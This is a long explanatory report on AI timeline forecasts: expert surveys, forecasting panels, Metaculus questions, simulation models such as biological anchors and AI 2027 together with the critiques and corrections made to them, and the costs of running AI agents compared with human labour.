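The effect also appears in other questions and in earlier surveys. For retail salespeople, the median respondent who filled in probabilities gave full automation a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who filled in years put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

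From the answers of one half of the sample, Grace and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years of 2023, or by 2040. From the other half, they calculated a 50% chance within 34 years, or by 2057. They do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally, which produces the published date of 2047. The 17-year gap between the two halves is larger than the change in the published date between 2022 and 2023. That change was still real, because even the later of the two 2023 dates is earlier than the combined date from 2022.

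### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them by minimising the squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's. Suppose one person gave the median answers for HLMI, which are a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5 and a median of 20 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

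For each future year, they then average the probabilities of arrival by that year across all the people's curves. The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years instead would give absurd results because some respondents give enormous numbers. The median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years.

The gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski found that at least 15% of the fits were extremely poor, often because the curve matched two points and missed the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The combined forecast hardly changed when he replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through every point, or with the Weibull and other standard distributions. Three answers determine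 a person's curve fairly well over the decades that the headline dates cover, and most of the gamma fits were already acceptable.

The choice of how to combine respondents' curves matters much more. For example, five respondents might each be certain of a different year, 2030, 2035, 2045, 2080 and 2200. The mean of their curves rises by 20 percentage points at each of those years, so it reaches 60% in 2045 and 80% in 2080. The median is zero until 2045 and 100% from then on, because a majority is by then certain that the event has happened. The mean therefore includes disagreement between respondents as uncertainty about the date, while the median leaves much of that disagreement out.

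Adamczewski used the median and also pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, giving each question equal weight.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

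His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the HLMI forecast from the same survey. It also reaches 80% earlier than either separate forecast. This earlier date comes from using the median, not from pooling, because an equal mixture of two curves always lies between them.

He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether he combines years or probabilities. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 10% and the other 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, while the geometric method gives 1.0%. The geometric method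 fails on the survey data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole group's forecast zero.

Adamczewski is more confident about pooling the two questions. He checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey, and seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later one. Pooling prevents people from reporting only one date, but it produces a date for an event that no respondent was considering. Publishing both dates together seems better, because the gap between them shows how unstable the answers are.

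The respondents disagree more than any single curve can show. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near zero and near certainty. Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked how far their views on when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

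### A panel with a looser cost limit

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent forecasts, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave in April and May 2026. The panel is surveyed regularly and includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

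The last condition is weaker than cost parity. If a person costs $60 an hour, a system that does the same work for $300 would qualify, although few employers would choose it on price. The date therefore falls between first availability and cost parity.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

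The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree by 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would then reach 50% in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since the medians of two separate questions need not belong to the same person.)

The panel's agreement that the system exists is also slightly different from the system existing, because experts could argue for years about whether a system meets the definition, or a majority could accept one that falls short. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier dispute over this distinction. The institute had presented some answers as plain probabilities, although the question was what share of panelists would later choose a certain description. It corrected the wording after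 readers objected.

The panel's definition of AGI sets a high standard of quality, but unlike HLMI it leaves out physical work and allows a cost five times that of a person. On balance, AGI should therefore arrive before HLMI. Yet the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put HLMI at 2042, before the panel's 2050 for AGI, even though they answered 16 months earlier, when AI was less capable. The definitions cannot explain this order, so differences in who answered and how the questions were structured evidently outweigh the difference in cost conditions.

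### Forecasts without a cost limit

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts. Two of its questions are about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. According to Longterm Wiki, the general system must pass a very hard Turing test by seeming human in conversation, and must assemble a complicated model car. It must also reach set scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and APPS, a test of programming. None of these criteria limits what the system costs to run.

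On 20 June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the weakly general system was 23 June 2028, with an interval from November 2026 to March 2032. In other readings from that summer, this median ranged from September 2027 to August 2028, and the median for the general system ranged from November 2030 to October 2032. The earliest median for the weakly general system, 3 September 2027, had an interval from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. These intervals run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so they are narrower than 80% intervals.

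The Metaculus medians have not moved earlier as the AI Impacts dates did. In early 2025, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, with an interval from October 2026 to April 2038. The median for the weakly general system was October 2027. The date for the general system has since moved later by between seven months and two and a half years.

The Metaculus forecast of 2031 and the AI Impacts forecast of 2042 can both be reasonable, since only the second requires AI to be cheap. But the 11-year difference isn't an estimate of how much longer AI will take to become cheap, because HLMI, the AI Impacts milestone, also requires every ability, while the general system on Metaculus needs only a short list.

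Looser definitions give even earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, regardless of cost. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about researchers in general.

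### How far to trust the dates

Experts have repeatedly underestimated near-term AI progress. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives an example in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2022 the AI Impacts respondents thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later, when AI could arguably already do it, they said 2025.

The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score on its hard section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The problems change every quarter, so later scores could be lower.

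Superforecasters have been cautious too. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, although eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos result.

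These errors are a good reason to move forecasts of first availability earlier, at least for software and other work that developers can test automatically. They are much weaker evidence about cost. A model's score on a programming test is the same whether each solution costs ten cents or a hundred dollars, so experts could underestimate every score and still be right about when the work becomes cheap, or they could be too pessimistic about both the scores and the cost.

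The errors are also a poor guide to the date of HLMI, which depends on when AI masters the last task. Faster progress in programming brings that date forward if AI then speeds up research on the remaining problems, but otherwise one difficult task is enough to delay it. An expert whose forecast for Python was three years too late might still have forecast HLMI too early.

None of these surveys' 50% dates for HLMI has passed, so nobody can check the forecasts directly yet. The first date to pass will be the 10% date of 2027, and if HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast. A forecaster who gave HLMI a 10% chance by then gave a 90% chance to its not arriving, while one who gave it 1% gave that outcome 99%, so the result would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

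## How do models turn uncertain inputs into an arrival date?

A forecaster who builds a model estimates the things the arrival date depends on, such as how capable a system has to be and how fast AI is improving, and calculates the date from them. She gives each of these uncertain inputs a probability distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for every input from its distribution, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. She then takes the median and the 80% interval of those dates. More runs make these figures steadier but don't correct a poor input or a mistake in the formula.

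### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this type is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated when someone would be able to afford to train such a system, based on how much computation the training would take, what computation costs, and how much a developer would be willing to spend.

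Nobody knew how much computation training advanced AI would take, so Cotra used comparisons from biology as anchors. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 basic arithmetic operations between birth and adulthood, which gave her a low estimate. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed perhaps 10^41, which gave her a high estimate. Her other anchors fell between these two, and most were estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution, which covered many powers of ten.

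She then estimated how fast the affordable amount of computation would grow. She assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that the largest training budget would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the economy. Together these trends amount to about 1.3 doublings a year. At that rate, a requirement 1,000 times larger delays the date by nearly eight years, and by more once budget growth slows. The probability that training is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below what a developer could buy that year.

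Cotra's median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had settled on a less demanding definition, AI that could automate much of AI research, and partly because she gave more weight to kinds of training that need less computation. Her model counts the cost of training, so her dates are for when such AI first becomes available. They also depend on the assumption that a developer who can afford enough computation will know how to use it.

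### Extending the time horizon

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from a measured trend in AI capabilities. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon, starting from the 15 minutes at 80% success measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main inputs are below, with 80% intervals in brackets. A year here means 2,000 hours of work.

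| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years [1 month to 1,200 years] | 1.5 months [16 hours to 2 years] |
| Present doubling time | 4.5 months [2.5 to 9] | 4.5 months [2.5 to 9] |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

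Lifland thinks a system that can do six months of real work could automate large coding projects. He set the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the best in the field.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, that is 73 months, which leads to spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it is only 37 months, which leads to spring 2028. Three runs of a simplified simulation might look like this:

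| Doubling time drawn | Requirement drawn | Growth drawn | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 year | Constant | 39 | 2028 |
| 6 months | 10 years | Constant | 98 | 2033 |
| 6 months | 1 month | Accelerating | 38 | 2028 |

The full version also adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than those they have released. It shortens the wait further because AI helps with AI research. In Lifland's median estimate, algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists, and the speed-up grows gradually until then, so even the runs with "constant" doublings accelerate in calendar time.

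### Adding gaps to a benchmark

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks for which METR has human scores. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI will average a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They then list what such a system would still lack and estimate how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives the median estimates in months.

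| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

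The simulation calculates the first gap from time horizons and draws the other six from log-normal distributions. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, so a run that draws a long wait for one gap will probably draw long waits for the others. This seems sensible, because whatever makes AI bad at working without tests may also make it bad at large codebases.

The simulation adds up the gaps and converts the total into calendar time. AI's help with research shortens that time, but in the simulation, growth in computing power halves from 2029 if no superhuman coder has arrived, and growth in the research workforce slows from about 2028. Runs in which the coder hasn't arrived by then therefore tend to produce much later dates, which lengthens the distribution's right tail. An author at the AI Futures Project explained the long tail of the group's later model in the same way, and added that bad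 news about progress could make the forecast less certain by spreading it over more years.

### Why median inputs may not give the median date

When the formula adds skewed quantities, using the median of every input instead of running the simulation usually gives a date that is too early.

Suppose a system has two gaps left to close, and each is equally likely to take 2, 6 or 18 months. If the two times are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 4, 8, 8, 12, 20, 20, 24, 24 and 36 months. The median total is 20 months, which is longer than the 12 months given by adding the two 6-month medians, because one 18-month gap is enough to make the total long and five of the nine totals include at least one.

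If the two gaps always took the same time, the total could only be 4, 12 or 36, and its median would be 12. But the chance of a total of 36 would rise from one in nine to one in three. Correlation therefore brings the median of the total closer to the sum of the medians and makes the total more uncertain.

Lifland's medians for the six log-normal gaps add up to 24.5 months. With his intervals and a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, the median total is roughly 30 months. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the median total would be 24.5 months, with an 80% interval from about 4 months to more than 12 years.

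The first method has a different problem, because one of its inputs is a choice between three kinds of growth, with constant doublings as the middle option. A run with every input at its median would therefore use constant doublings and ignore acceleration. But 45% of Lifland's runs include acceleration, which brings the date forward by three years in the example above.

### The results and the first corrections

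The table shows the medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% intervals in brackets. The FutureSearch column combines three professional forecasters.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 [2025 to 2039] | 2027 [2025 to 2033] | – |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | 2029 [2026 to 2052] | – | – |
| Benchmark and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 [2025 to after 2050] | 2027 [2025 to 2044] | 2032 [2026 to after 2050] |
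| Benchmark and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 [2026 to 2095] | – | – |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 [2026 to after 2050] | 2028 [2026 to 2040] | 2033 [2027 to after 2050] |

The three medians for the gaps method in April range from 2027 to 2032, although the forecasters used the same model. The five-year difference comes entirely from their inputs.

The May figures are Lifland's alone. A month after publication he revised both methods, using suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. He estimated how far each change moved the median, in months:

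| Change | Time horizon | Benchmark and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Acceleration may begin later, at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New estimates of workforce growth | 0 | +4 |
| New estimates of computing growth | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about the strength of acceleration | +1 | +1 |
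| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

The separate effects don't add up exactly to the totals. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each one and warned that the medians were not precise to within a month or two.

The biggest change was to how research effort turns into progress. In the new version, each doubling of total effort gives the same amount of progress, so extra help from AI brings the date forward by less. The late end of the forecast moved much further than the median. For the time-horizon method, the median moved a year and a half, from August 2027 to February 2029, while the 90th percentile moved 13 years.

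### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the forecast, objecting mainly to its assumed acceleration. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028 wherever it starts, even if AI could at first only do tasks that take people 15 nanoseconds.

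titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. The accelerating curve missed METR's earlier measurements, and the figure for AI's effect on research fell below 1 a few years back, implying that AI had once slowed research down. titotal then showed that two different curves could fit METR's data about equally well, although one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

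The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a full reply in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data and that they had explained the acceleration poorly, but they now thought acceleration was more likely than their original estimate of 45%. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which it can reach after a finite amount of progress only if the doublings speed up. Second, very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that has these skills for a one-year project may need little more for a two-year project.

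The first argument shows at most that growth must accelerate eventually. It doesn't establish when the acceleration starts, and the forecast date depends on that. Lifland guessed that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings, he found his formula too aggressive at short horizons. This supports part of titotal's objection, because in 45% of the original runs the acceleration began at a horizon of 15 minutes.

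The reply to the 15-nanosecond example was that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed on its own. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. This is a fair answer, but it means the starting values have to be chosen together, and the original model had no rule for doing so.

### The coding error

The poor fit to the past came largely from a coding mistake. In the model, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Lifland meant the multiplier minus 1 to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make the multiplier 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 halfway. The code instead applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 halfway and values below 1 in the past.

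The simulation therefore overestimated how much AI would speed up research long before the superhuman coder arrived. Correcting this alone moves the median of the time-horizon method nine months later. With the May changes as well, Lifland's median moves from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 falls from about 55% to about 30%.

After the correction, the accelerating curve fits the past much better, but the constant one fits the earliest measurements worse. The forecasters admit that the better fit was mostly luck, since they had never run the model backwards before publishing it, and that they would have found the error if they had.

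They also found a mistake in the graph of time horizons published with *AI 2027*. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon was 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. As titotal had pointed out, the curve was a simplified illustration and did not come from the simulation. It rose faster during 2025 than the model's central path, so anyone who compared new AI systems with it was using a stricter test than the forecast required.

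titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland replies that some decisions require a forecast anyway. Someone who spends years at law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless soon, whether or not they make an explicit forecast. He is right, but that doesn't mean a detailed simulation should move the forecast far from what a simple extrapolation gives.

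### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December the group published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which no longer uses RE-Bench or the list of gaps. It divides the future into three stages: AI automates coding, then it automates research taste (the ability to choose which experiments are worth running), and then an intelligence explosion may follow. The first stage ends with the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

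This model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. A company can double it by using twice as much computation or by finding methods that get the same result with half as much. The original version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an automated coder. It again allowed for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last.

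AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

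The last change was a matter of judgement. Cutting the requirement to a third of its length saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a constant doubling time of four months. A one-year horizon was still more than ten doublings above METR's best result at the time, which was 1.5 hours at 80% success. At four months each, those doublings would take until the second half of 2029, so the mid-2028 forecast depends on the doublings getting faster.

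### Three routes to an automated coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, because it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. One alternative uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an automated coder.

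They prefer the other alternative, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A simple version needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for other starting values, counting from August 2026.

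| Uplift today | Doubling time | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The two lowest starting values come from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. At the high end, the uplift reported in surveys of Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures imply that the part above 1 doubled every two months, or every three and a half months after correcting for an unusually strong new model.

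But the surveys are weak evidence of a trend. The first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change of method. Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time than the surveys imply, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

All three routes gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had estimated each route without knowing the others' answers. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but concede they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

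The August forecasts are slightly earlier than those of April. They also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the group had not made clear before. If a government or a company deliberately slows development, the automated coder could arrive well after the forecast date without showing that the model was wrong.

### Comparing reality with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also checks its forecasts by comparing events with its *AI 2027* scenario. If a measure takes 24 months to rise as far as it does in 18 months of the scenario, progress on that measure is running at 75% of the scenario's pace. The group used an overall pace of about 65% in April 2026, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At a steady 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

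Some of the scenario's predictions were much less accurate than others. It predicted that China would concentrate its AI projects and computing power in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project sees little sign of this. The scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, which is arguably not evidence of how fast the technology is advancing. Uplift is also lower than the scenario predicted, partly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of its starting level.

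A pace of 75% is still a good result for such a detailed scenario. But the forecasters are grading their own work, and so far they can only grade the part of the scenario before AI research accelerates sharply. In 2027 the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Progress could continue at 75% of the scenario's pace until then and fall far behind afterward.

### How much rests on judgement

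Measurements supply only a small part of these models. In the gaps method, for example, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would reach the target in 2026. In the simulation, they used their own intervals instead of this result, with Lifland entering September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic entering August 2025 to November 2026.

The estimates of the gaps' sizes are based on even less data. To estimate how long AI would need to learn to work without ready-made tests, Lifland guessed three ranges and used an AI model, o3-mini, to combine them. He accepted the result, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed about right. In December 2025 the forecasters added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and said they saw no way to avoid this because there is too little evidence.

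In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's date came from Kokotajlo's median, which was roughly 2027 when the team began writing, rather than from the simulation. Kokotajlo felt at the time that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps. The timelines forecast came later and mainly set out the team's reasoning. Moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes to its dates.

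The forecasters make a final adjustment for whatever their models leave out. In April 2025 the gaps method gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he chose 2030 as his overall forecast because he suspected unknown problems. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, similarly adjusted the new model's results. His simulation gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

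## Will the first capable systems cost more to run than people?

Lifland and Jurkovic allowed only about six months for making a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough. Earlier forecasters often allowed no time at all, because they expected that anyone who could train such a system could also run huge numbers of copies. This argument is weaker for newer models, which solve hard problems by using far more computation on each one. The evidence so far suggests that AI agents do most of the tasks they can manage for much less than a person would charge, but become expensive on the hardest ones.

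### Training costs and running costs

Holden Karnofsky set out the older argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Using figures based on Cotra's biological anchors, he assumed that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running it takes 10^14 per second. The computation used for training would be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

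The same ratio implies a tiny running cost. If the training run costs $10 billion, another $10 billion would buy the developer 300 million years of work, at about $30 a year or less than half a cent an hour. Almost any wage is higher, so the first capable systems would reach cost parity with people as soon as they became available.

A developer that had spent all its money renting computers for training couldn't run all these copies at once. But it would only need to raise the same amount again, which should be easier with a working system to show investors.

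Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the argument into a model of how quickly AI could automate the economy. His best guesses were that, with 2020 algorithms, AGI would take 10^36 operations to train and 10^16 per second to run. With his other assumptions, these imply that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time someone trained AGI. His model also checks whether there is enough computing power to cheaply replace the people doing each task, and he found that a shortage rarely held automation back.

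These ratios are so large partly because both men assumed that training would take enormous amounts of computation. If AGI needs much less, it will arrive sooner, but its developer will be able to run fewer copies. Davidson acknowledges that if training takes fewer than 10^28 operations, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. If running AGI takes as much computation as he assumes, 10^28 operations would be enough for only about 32,000 years of work. The argument that copies will be cheap to run is therefore weakest in the scenarios where AGI arrives earliest.

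Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a more modest forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Spending more computation on each answer

Karnofsky's calculation gives the system a fixed running cost, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of steps before they answer, have no fixed running cost. Cottier points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that these models do better the more their users spend on running them.

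Davidson had already considered this possibility, citing an experiment in which OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to each maths problem and then picked the best. This improved the results as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer might make up for a training run that was 10 times too small by giving the system 100 times as much computation when it runs. Davidson estimated that such trades could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and accounting for them made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

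Developers with enough computing power to run many copies of a system thus have a reason to run fewer copies and spend more on each. The first system to show a capability may be a small model that needs more than the usual computing power per task to do so. It would arrive earlier than a larger model that needs only the usual amount, but each task would cost more.

In the $10 billion example, a system that needed 1,000 times as much computation for the same work would still cost only about $3.60 an hour. At 10,000 times as much, it would cost $36. At 100,000 times as much, it would cost $360, which is more than most people earn in an hour, and the number of copies would fall from 300 million to 3,000. The older argument therefore holds even if systems need a great deal of extra thinking, but not if they need an unlimited amount.

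Increases of this size have happened before. According to Toby Ord, the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, while the models grew 4,000-fold. The tasks also became much longer, and better methods saved a lot of computation, so these figures alone don't show whether AI became more expensive compared with people.

### The cost of a finished task

An agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $40 per finished task, because it needs two attempts on average. Someone may also have to check each attempt, including the failures. The full cost is

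cost per success = (price per attempt + cost of checking an attempt) / success rate

Suppose a programming job takes a person two hours at $120 an hour, which costs $240, and checking the AI's work takes 15 minutes, which costs $30. The table shows what the AI would cost under different assumptions.

| Case | Price per attempt | Checking | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | $20 | $30 | 50% | $100 |
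| Ordinary job with automatic tests | $20 | $0 | 50% | $40 |
| Harder job | $20 | $30 | 20% | $250 |
| Harder job, more computation | $100 | $30 | 60% | $217 |
| Very hard job, free AI | $0 | $30 | 10% | $300 |

On the harder job, spending five times as much on each attempt makes the finished work cheaper, because there are fewer failures to pay for and check. A high price per attempt therefore does not by itself show that a system is uneconomic. On the very hard job, checking alone costs more than hiring a person, so cheaper computation cannot make the system as cheap as a person while its success rate is below 12.5%.

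The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. Often it does, since an agent that lacks some skill will fail at the same job every time. Suppose the AI always succeeds at half of the ordinary jobs and never at the other half. The best policy is to try once and give the failures to a person, which costs $20 + $30 + half of $240, or $170 per job. That still saves money, but only half as much as the $100 in the table suggests. (A single attempt is worth making whenever the formula gives a figure below the person's wage, so the formula still shows correctly whether to use the AI at all.)

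The cost per success also rises steeply with the length of the task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, and each attempt costs $10 for every hour a person would need. If its chance of success halves with every further two hours, and checking is free, a four-hour task costs $160 per success, compared with $480 for a person at $120 an hour. An eight-hour task costs $1,280, compared with $960 for the person. The agent and the person cost the same at about seven hours. Cutting the agent's price to a tenth would raise that to about 14 hours, and so would doubling its time horizon to four hours. Agents that get through the early part of a task may be less likely to fail later, in which case the cost rises more slowly.

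METR (2026) considers money a more natural unit than time for comparing people and agents on the same scale. But the human cost can be uncertain too. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as work that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge. If an experienced colleague could do the job in 30 minutes, her wages would be $60, and the AI would no longer be cheaper at $100.

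### Ord's analysis of METR's cost curves

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimates the hourly cost of AI agents. It divides the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working hours.

Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how several models' time horizons increase as METR allows more spending. He couldn't get the answer from METR's total spending on its tests, because METR keeps spending until a model stops improving, and sometimes for much longer.

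Ord marked two points on each curve. The hourly cost is lowest at the "sweet spot". Up to that point, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it by less. At the "saturation point", 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Doubling the spending there would add about 7% to the horizon and raise the hourly cost by 87%. Ord acknowledges that the 1% threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

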